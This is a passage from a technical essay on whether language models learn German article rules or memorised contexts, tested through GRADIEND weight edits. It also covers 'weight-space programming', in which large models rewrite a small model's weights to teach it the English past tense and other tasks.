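Even in the third edit, a rise of 1.85 points would seldom be enough for "die" to overtake "der". Most of the shifts in GermanBERT are below one point. Nearly all are statistically significant, but with thousands of test sentences, even very small shifts can be. The first edit raised "die" in the feminine genitive by less than 0.005 points, which was still significant at the strictest level the study uses.

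Average probabilities are also a poor measure of how far an edit has spread inside the network. If an edit adds 0.5 to the score of "die" in every sentence, a probability of 1% rises to about 1.6%, while a probability of 0.01% rises to about 0.016%. The first increase is about a hundred times larger, although the internal change is the same. The logarithm of the ratio between the two articles' probabilities, the kind of measure that Solinsky and Pakhomov used for verbs, would change by the same amount in both cases.

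Some edits look almost perfectly local. An edit from "der" to "des" computed from the feminine and neuter genitive raised "des" in GermanBERT by 3.70 points in the feminine genitive but by only 0.08 in the feminine dative. The model may have represented the two cases separately, or "des" may have been so unlikely in the dative that no moderate edit could have raised it visibly.

The edit from the two nominatives had very different effects in the six models:

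| Model | Parameters | Masculine nominative (trained) | Feminine dative | Feminine genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GermanBERT | 109 million | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GermanGPT-2 | 124 million | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| EuroBERT | 212 million | 7.36 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| GBERT | 336 million | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| ModernGBERT | 1.06 billion | 10.67 | 7.28 | 3.09 |
| LLaMA | 3.2 billion | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

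ModernGBERT gives the best evidence for spillover, because the shifts are large and more than two thirds of the effect carries over to the feminine dative. However, this edit also raised "die" by 1.26 points in the text without articles, so it may partly have made "die" more likely everywhere.

Drechsel and colleagues tentatively suggest that larger models may memorise less, since LLaMA showed less spillover. LLaMA's results do not support this. Its edits hardly worked in the gender and case they were computed for, so little could spill over, and the spillover was considerable relative to that small effect. The edit computed from the feminine accusative and genitive raised "die" by 0.04 points in the masculine nominative, but by 0.00 in the feminine genitive it was computed for.

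Drechsel and colleagues also tested LLaMA and GermanGPT-2 differently from the other models. These two models process text from left to right, so they reach a German article before the noun whose gender determines it. The researchers therefore added a small classifier that chooses among the six articles using the average of the hidden states of the next few tokens, five in LLaMA and three in GermanGPT-2. They trained the classifier with the rest of the model frozen, and they describe its accuracy as "not too great". The results for these two models show how this classifier responds to changes in the network. Nobody tested which article LLaMA chooses when it generates German and has to produce the article before the noun.

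The labels were another source of error. Drechsel and colleagues checked 20 sentences from each cell by hand and found that spaCy had labelled 82% correctly (83% in an appendix table). Mixing up two cells could produce false spillover, because the edit for one cell would then be trained on sentences from the other. This was a problem for "des", where 7 of 23 articles labelled as masculine were neuter. But spaCy rarely confused the three cells of "der", and most of its errors there involved other words, such as the relative pronoun "der". Wrong labels are therefore unlikely to explain the spillover from "der" to "die".

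More seriously, the study does not compare its edits with random edits of equal size, the last of the five checks described earlier. The text without articles cannot replace this comparison, because the model rarely gives "der" much probability there, so little can shift to "die".

### Edits that change the same weights

The second line of evidence compares the edits themselves. For each one, Drechsel and colleagues listed the 1,000 weights with the largest entries in w_d, ignoring the sign. If lists A and B have 800 weights in common, their overlap is 80%. They grouped edits that swap the same two articles and recorded the highest overlap between any two edits in a group. These are the averages over the six models:

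| Articles swapped | Highest overlap |
|---|---|
| der and die | 84.0% |
| der and dem | 89.9% |
| der and des | 82.3% |
| das and die | 75.6% |
| das and dem | 76.0% |
| das and des | 75.1% |
| dem and des | 80.4% |
| Control group | 38.9% |

The control group consists of four edits, each between feminine and neuter or between accusative and dative. Each combination of these genders and cases has a different article, so no two edits swap the same pair of articles.

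Taking the highest value favours groups with more edits. The control group has more pairs to choose from than six of the seven other groups, so this bias tends to reduce their difference from the control group. The overlap also does not depend on using the same sentences. The two edits between "das" and "die" share about three quarters of their top weights even though they have no cell in common, since one uses nominatives and the other accusatives. The difference from the control group also remained for other list lengths up to 10,000.

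Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *The GRADIEND Python Package*, found a similar pattern in multilingual BERT when they averaged results over three training runs. German edits that swap the same articles shared more weights than others. In some cases, the difference between English "he" and "she" was also associated with German masculine and feminine gender, so the model may not fully separate grammatical gender from the gender of people. They present these patterns as hypotheses because they included no null controls.

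LLaMA's edits between "der" and "die" overlap by 91.7%, more than any other model's. If a high overlap is a sign of memorisation, this is a further reason to doubt that LLaMA relies less on memory.

### A rule with a shared last step

A network that follows the grammar perfectly, without relying on memorised contexts, could also produce the overlap and the spillover. Its early layers might compute the noun's gender and its middle layers the case, and a later layer might combine the two to select a cell in the table of articles. The network would then have to raise the score of the word in that cell. The masculine nominative and the feminine dative would share this last step because the article for both is "der".

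An edit from "der" to "die" can succeed by changing that last step. It would then affect every cell with "der", as in the spillover pattern, even though the network had distinguished the cells correctly before that step. Two edits computed from different cells would also change many of the same weights. The control group cannot rule this out, because its edits swap different words and so have different last steps. They would be expected to overlap less whether the network uses rules or memorised contexts.

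GRADIEND's formula makes it plausible that these edits change a shared last step, if one exists. D is the gradient of s("die") − s("der") whatever the noun's gender and case, so the calculation of every such edit starts from the same difference between two output scores and works backwards through the network. Training also rewards any change that raises the score of "die" relative to "der" in the trained sentences and, as shown above, does not penalise spillover.

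Drechsel and Herbold originally excluded the prediction layers from GRADIEND so that the edit would change the language model itself. However, they included the embeddings, and models like BERT commonly use the same vectors to read words and to score them. If the German study treated these vectors as embeddings, the edits could change the output scores of "der" and "die" directly. In GermanBERT, the vectors for these two words together have 1,536 entries, enough to fill the list of 1,000 weights. The overlap in the control group would also make sense, because some of its edits share an article. For example, "die" is swapped with "das" in one edit and with "der" in another. The study does not report which layers the top weights belong to, so this explanation is a guess, though it would be easy to check.

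Any rule for German articles also requires some memorisation. Nothing about the word "Tisch" (table) shows that it is masculine, so speakers and models have to learn each noun's gender separately. The two accounts differ on whether the model uses a stored gender to find the article or goes straight from the surrounding words to "der".

Drechsel and colleagues also argue that if models do not learn such a small and regular system through rules, they will not learn more complex systems that way either. It is at least as plausible that they will. Memorising the contexts of six very frequent words takes a network little capacity. A regular past tense covers thousands of verbs, many of them rare, so learning a rule for it saves much more capacity.

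The study therefore gives good evidence against the idea that each combination of gender and case has a separate route to an article, but little evidence about whether the model uses gender and case before it reaches the word "der".

### An experiment that could tell them apart

The missing comparison is between edits that make the same grammatical change to different words. German "dieser" (this) suits this purpose, because it has the same pattern as "der". It is "dieser" in the masculine nominative and the feminine dative and genitive, and "diese" in the feminine nominative and accusative. An experimenter could compare the edit from "der" to "die" in the nominative with three others:

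| Second edit | Same words? | Same grammatical change? |
|---|---|---|
| "der" to "die", from feminine dative to accusative | Yes | No |
| "dem" to "das", from neuter dative to accusative | No | No |
| "dieser" to "diese", from masculine to feminine nominative | No | Yes |

The German study covers only the first two kinds of comparison. If the network uses a general representation of gender, the edit to "dieser" should share more weights with the original edit than the edit from "dem" to "das" does, especially in the layers before the model selects a word. In that case, the overlap in the first row should come mostly from the last layers. If the network has only associations between words and their contexts, the third row should show no more overlap than the second.

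Spillover could be tested the same way. The experimenter would leave the embeddings out of the edit, as Drechsel and Herbold did in their later comparison of methods, and would also leave out the last few layers. Repeating the edit with fewer and fewer of the upper layers would show whether spillover depends on them. If the model has learned a rule, an edit confined to the layers that process gender should leave "Ich helfe der Frau" unchanged but turn "dieser Mann" into "diese Mann". If the edit still spilled over from "der" but had no effect on "dieser", that would be much stronger evidence of memorised associations than anything in the present results.

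It would also help to enforce the "do-not-change" sentences directly, by testing the edited model on feminine datives during training and penalising any change in their articles, instead of training the encoder to output zero for them. If the resulting edit replaced "der" only in the masculine nominative, even for nouns that weren't used to compute it, the model would have to contain something that separates the masculine nominative from the feminine dative. However, a search that can adjust a hundred million weights might create this distinction instead of finding it. The experimenter would have to keep the edit small and compute it from few nouns, so that success with other nouns depended on what the model had already learned.

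## Past-tense behaviour written directly into the weights

ROME uses gradients to find its target vector, and GRADIEND builds its edits from them. In November 2026, researchers reported an approach they call weight-space programming, which needs no gradients. One language model reads another's weights, runs a few tests and rewrites some of those weights.

The first report was "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming", a blog post by Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing about 0.016% of its weights. The model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, had often repeated itself until it ran out of space, and the main effect of the edit was to stop these loops.

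A control experiment suggests that the edit removed an obstacle rather than adding mathematical ability. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news article, Takehi and colleagues also had Astra edit a model that rarely got into loops, and its score rose only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Similarly, an edit for the past tense might teach a model to inflect verbs or only get it to use an ability it already has.

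### Sixteen verbs and no examples in the prompt

Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, tested the approach on six tasks, including the English past tense. In most of their experiments, the model being edited was Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 layers and 494 million parameters. Four of the strongest models available made the edits: GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

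Each editor worked in a Python session with access to the small model's weights. It received sixteen pairs, such as "dance" and "danced" or "feel" and "felt", and the exact format of the test. Each test prompt had the label "Input" with a verb after it and, on the next line, the label "Output", where the model had to write the past tense. The editor could run the small model 50 times, on up to 64 prompts at once, and the software rejected code that computed gradients in the usual ways. The test used 124 other verbs. Skianis and Likas repeated it with up to three random selections of verbs:

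| Method | Correct past tenses |
|---|---|
| No edit, no examples in the prompt | 0% |
| No edit, sixteen examples in the prompt | 93.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1's edits | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5's edits | 90.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra's edits | 90.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon's edits | 96.8% |
| Four kinds of gradient training on the sixteen examples | 91.9% to 93.5% |

The editors had an advantage over gradient training because they already knew English. All except Astra added examples from their own knowledge, and for the past tense these covered about 97% of the test verbs that were meant to be hidden. Skianis and Likas therefore repeated the experiment, allowing the editors to use only the sixteen pairs. Gemini's accuracy fell to 89.8% and Astra's stayed at 90.6%. Fable, which they tested on only one selection of verbs, fell from 92.7% to 84.7%. Gradient training reached about 96% when given the editors'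 extra verbs. Sixteen pairs are therefore enough for around 90% accuracy, but Gemini's lead probably came from its additional examples.

Gemini's edits also raised past-tense accuracy in two models from other families, from 0% to 93.5% in Llama-3.2-1B and to 97.6% in Mistral-7B. Skianis and Likas do not report regular and irregular verbs separately, though that comparison would be more informative about morphology than the overall score.

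The edits depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Fable's edits averaged 88.5% accuracy over all six tasks when the prompt used the labels "Input" and "Output", but 13% when it used "Q" and "A". With sixteen examples in the prompt, the unedited model still got 89% right under the new labels. When Skianis and Likas told Astra in advance about four wordings, its edits averaged 78% on those four but only 21% on five others. Gradient training did little better on those five, at 17% to 30%.

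### A neuron that detects the prompt format

The most common strategy made use of something researchers had discovered in 2023. When a prompt contains examples of a task, they shift the hidden state of the prompt's last token in nearly the same direction whatever the question is. This shift is the task vector. An editor can measure it by running the same questions with and without examples and averaging the difference:

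v = average of (h with examples − h without examples)

Here h is the last token's hidden state in a chosen layer. Adding v to the hidden state of a prompt without examples makes the model behave much as if the prompt had some.

To make the shift permanent, the editor overwrites an MLP neuron that is almost never active. In Qwen models, each neuron has two sets of input weights, g and u, and adds the following to the hidden state:

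silu(g · x) × (u · x) × w

The vector x is the input to the MLP, w holds the neuron's output weights, and silu(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The editor looks for a vector k for which k · x is about 1 at the end of a prompt in the test format and about 0 in other text. It then sets

g = u = αk and w = v / (α × silu(α))

At the end of a test prompt, k · x = 1, so the neuron adds silu(α) × α × v / (α × silu(α)) = v, the whole task vector. With α = 5, it adds only 3% of v where k · x is 0.2, and 0.6% where k · x is 0.1. The neuron therefore works like an entry in the key-value memory described earlier, with the prompt format as its key and the task vector as its value.

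In this model each of the three vectors has 896 entries, so writing one neuron takes 2,688 numbers. Fable made the sparsest edits, changing a median of 8,512 weights, or about 0.002% of the model, over the six tasks. Opus typically changed more than four million, though by small amounts.

Skianis and Likas inspected the weights after 87 completed edits and found such neurons in only 32. Another 17 edits kept the existing keys and changed only the values, and 38 changed embeddings or other parts of the network. An edit that contains such a neuron may still work through other changes. For 47 edits of the first two kinds, Skianis and Likas applied the interpretable part separately from the rest. That part alone kept at least 90% of the accuracy in 37 cases, but in five others the remaining changes were responsible for the edit's effect.

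The editors probably knew the technique already. In 95 of 138 runs, they used the term "task vector" or the related "function vector" unprompted. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, thinks Astra's abilities in Takehi's experiments likewise came from training on earlier experiments by people.

A successful edit of this kind is also weak evidence of where a model stores an ability. Takehi and colleagues' edit changed layers 15 and 19 of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Hu and colleagues had Astra edit the same model for the same mathematics test three times, and all three edits changed layer 23 instead. One of them changed 1,023 weights and raised the score by 29 points, while another changed almost two million and raised it by 27. *WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that copying a finished edit into an independently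 trained network does not reproduce the gain, but using the same program to compute a new edit for that network does.

### When to inflect, not how

The task vector is the same for every verb, so it cannot contain individual past-tense forms such as "danced" and "felt". If an edit adds only this vector, the forms must come from the network's unedited weights. This is compatible with Xia and Kalita's finding that a constant vector cannot turn a verb into its past tense. The vector could mark the task as past tense, and later layers could then find the right form for each verb. The argument is weaker for edits that change millions of weights, because they have room to store individual forms, and Skianis and Likas have not ruled out that some do.

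The unedited model's results with fewer examples also suggest that it could already inflect verbs. A single example in the prompt raised its accuracy from 0% to 68%, and two raised it to 89%. One pair such as "dance" and "danced" can show a model what the task is, but it can't teach the model that the past tense of "feel" is "felt". Without an example, the prompt didn't make the task clear and the model usually copied the input, so the 0% is not evidence that it couldn't inflect verbs.

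In one past-tense run, Fable's first attempt with a task vector failed. It then found another wording of the question that the unedited model already answered correctly, and changed the weights so that the model processed the test format like that wording. This was the edit's main effect, though the edit also included a late-layer neuron that shifts the output between inflected forms.

These edits most resemble feature-value edits that work in only one prompt format. They make the model produce past-tense forms where it would otherwise repeat the verb, but the past tense of "dance" is still "danced". The same is probably true of gradient training on the sixteen pairs, which reached similar accuracy.

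To test a rule edit, an experimenter could give the editor pairs with an invented past tense, such as "dance" and "dancen", so that the model could not rely on a past tense it had learned from English text. Skianis and Likas did not try this, and they point out that their findings don't apply to tasks the model cannot do from examples. The test would also need ordinary sentences such as "Yesterday she danced", because a neuron that responds only to the "Input" and "Output" format could make the model write "dancen" for every test prompt without changing the rest of its English.

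### Editing without the answers

In another experiment, Skianis and Likas gave Gemini no past tenses at all. It received a one-sentence description of the task and the list of test verbs, and had to supply the answers itself. The edited model got every verb on the list right, which is unsurprising, since Gemini had been able to fit the edit to those verbs. They therefore also tested it on 30 verbs that Gemini had not been shown, and did the same for the other tasks. In a second version, Gemini received only sixteen inputs, again without answers. The table gives the accuracy on the 30 new items:

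| Task | All test inputs shown | Only sixteen inputs shown |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 87% | 97% |
| Country to capital | 17% | 93% |
| Antonyms | 7% | 93% |
| English to French | 0% | 67% |
| Doubling a number | 100% | 99% |
| Adding seven | 100% | 100% |

When Gemini had the full list of verbs, it produced a past-tense edit that combined a linear direction with a set of memorised irregular verbs. The edit worked on 26 of the 30 new verbs. For capitals, antonyms and French, Gemini stored the answers one by one, and the edits were almost useless for new items. Skianis and Likas conclude that the editor finds a rule if the task has one and otherwise memorises the answers.

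The results for sixteen inputs show that this is only part of the explanation. "Montevideo" cannot be worked out from the name "Uruguay", yet the edit for capitals transferred well when Gemini had seen just sixteen countries. The small model had already learned many capitals, so the edit only had to make it output them. When Gemini had the whole test list, it could get a perfect score by storing the answers, so it had little reason to look for an edit that would also work for other countries. In a further run with the full list of antonym inputs but no description of the task, its edit got 90% of the new items right. The failures on new items therefore seem to be due more to Gemini's choice of method than to the absence of a rule.

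The past-tense edit, with its general direction and list of exceptions, resembles the dual-mechanism account of the past tense. But Gemini designed the edit, so it is not evidence that the small model had stored its verbs that way during training. It is also unclear why the list was needed. If the direction made the model use its own past tense, it should have produced "felt" as easily as "danced". The direction may have favoured regular endings, or Gemini may have added the list to correct verbs that the small model gets wrong anyway. The small model misses about 6% even with sixteen examples. The four verbs that the edited model missed could help decide between these explanations, but Skianis and Likas do not list them.

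The arithmetic edits went further than the past-tense edit, because Gemini wrote circuits that worked on the digits of a number. With sixteen examples in the prompt, the unedited model scored only about 80% on the same tasks. A procedure written into the weights can therefore work better than giving the model examples, and a new past-tense ending might be added the same way. But these two circuits each changed nearly ten million weights, and the one for adding seven ruined the model for ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 17 to more than 750,000.

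### Side effects of neurons with several jobs

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) studies how to read and edit transformers directly from their weights. It calls a component editable if its behaviour can be changed, the model responds to the change, and everything unrelated stays the same. Oskin treats this as a trade-off, because any edit will have an effect if it is strong enough and be harmless if it is weak enough.

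The trade-off is worse for a neuron that several kinds of text activate. If an editor changes the neuron's output weights by Δw, the hidden state in each context changes by aΔw, where a is the neuron's activation in that context. Suppose the activation is 2 before past-tense verbs and 1 before quotations. An edit meant for the past tense will then also affect quotations, at half the strength. Making the edit smaller does not help, because it shrinks both effects by the same proportion.

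Most of the neurons a model uses probably serve more than one purpose. Oskin estimates that about three quarters of what a layer adds to the hidden state is a fixed linear function of the state it received, whatever word comes next, and that all of the layer's components contribute to it. To avoid disturbing neurons already in use, he installed a new association in a single spare one. This moved the target word from 578th place in the model's predictions to first and increased the loss on other text by a quarter of one percent. A rank-one update, the kind that ROME makes, increased that loss forty times as much and brought the word only into the top ten. Such an update can change the output weights of every neuron in the layer, including those that serve other purposes, which may explain much of the difference. Oskin tested associations between words in a small model he trained himself, so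 his result may not carry over to inflection.

The nearly silent neurons in Skianis and Likas's experiments serve the same purpose. None of the 44 edits that changed fewer than 100,000 weights raised perplexity by more than 5%, but 5 of the 14 edits that changed more than ten million weights did.

A neuron that was inactive before the edit can be active on several tasks afterwards, because the key in these edits detects the prompt format, which all six tasks share. In 23 working edits, the largest new neuron had a median activation of 6.1 on its own task, 4.0 on the other five tasks and 0.00 on ordinary text. A past-tense neuron is therefore also active when the model has to double a number, and perplexity on ordinary text can't reveal this.

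The overlap causes problems when one model has to do both tasks. Gemini's edits for the past tense and for doubling each worked well alone, but when Skianis and Likas added them together, past-tense accuracy fell from 96% to 0.8%. Astra wrote its doubling edit into a model that already contained its past-tense edit, without being told about the earlier edit, and past-tense accuracy fell from 93% to 38%.

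In another run, the researchers told Gemini that the model had already been edited and gave it the verb pairs used for that edit. Gemini compared the weights with the original model and found 22 past-tense neurons that were also active on numbers. It changed these neurons' input weights so that they stayed inactive on numbers, left their output weights unchanged, and used 446 other neurons for doubling. Accuracy stayed at 96% on the past tense and reached 94% on doubling.
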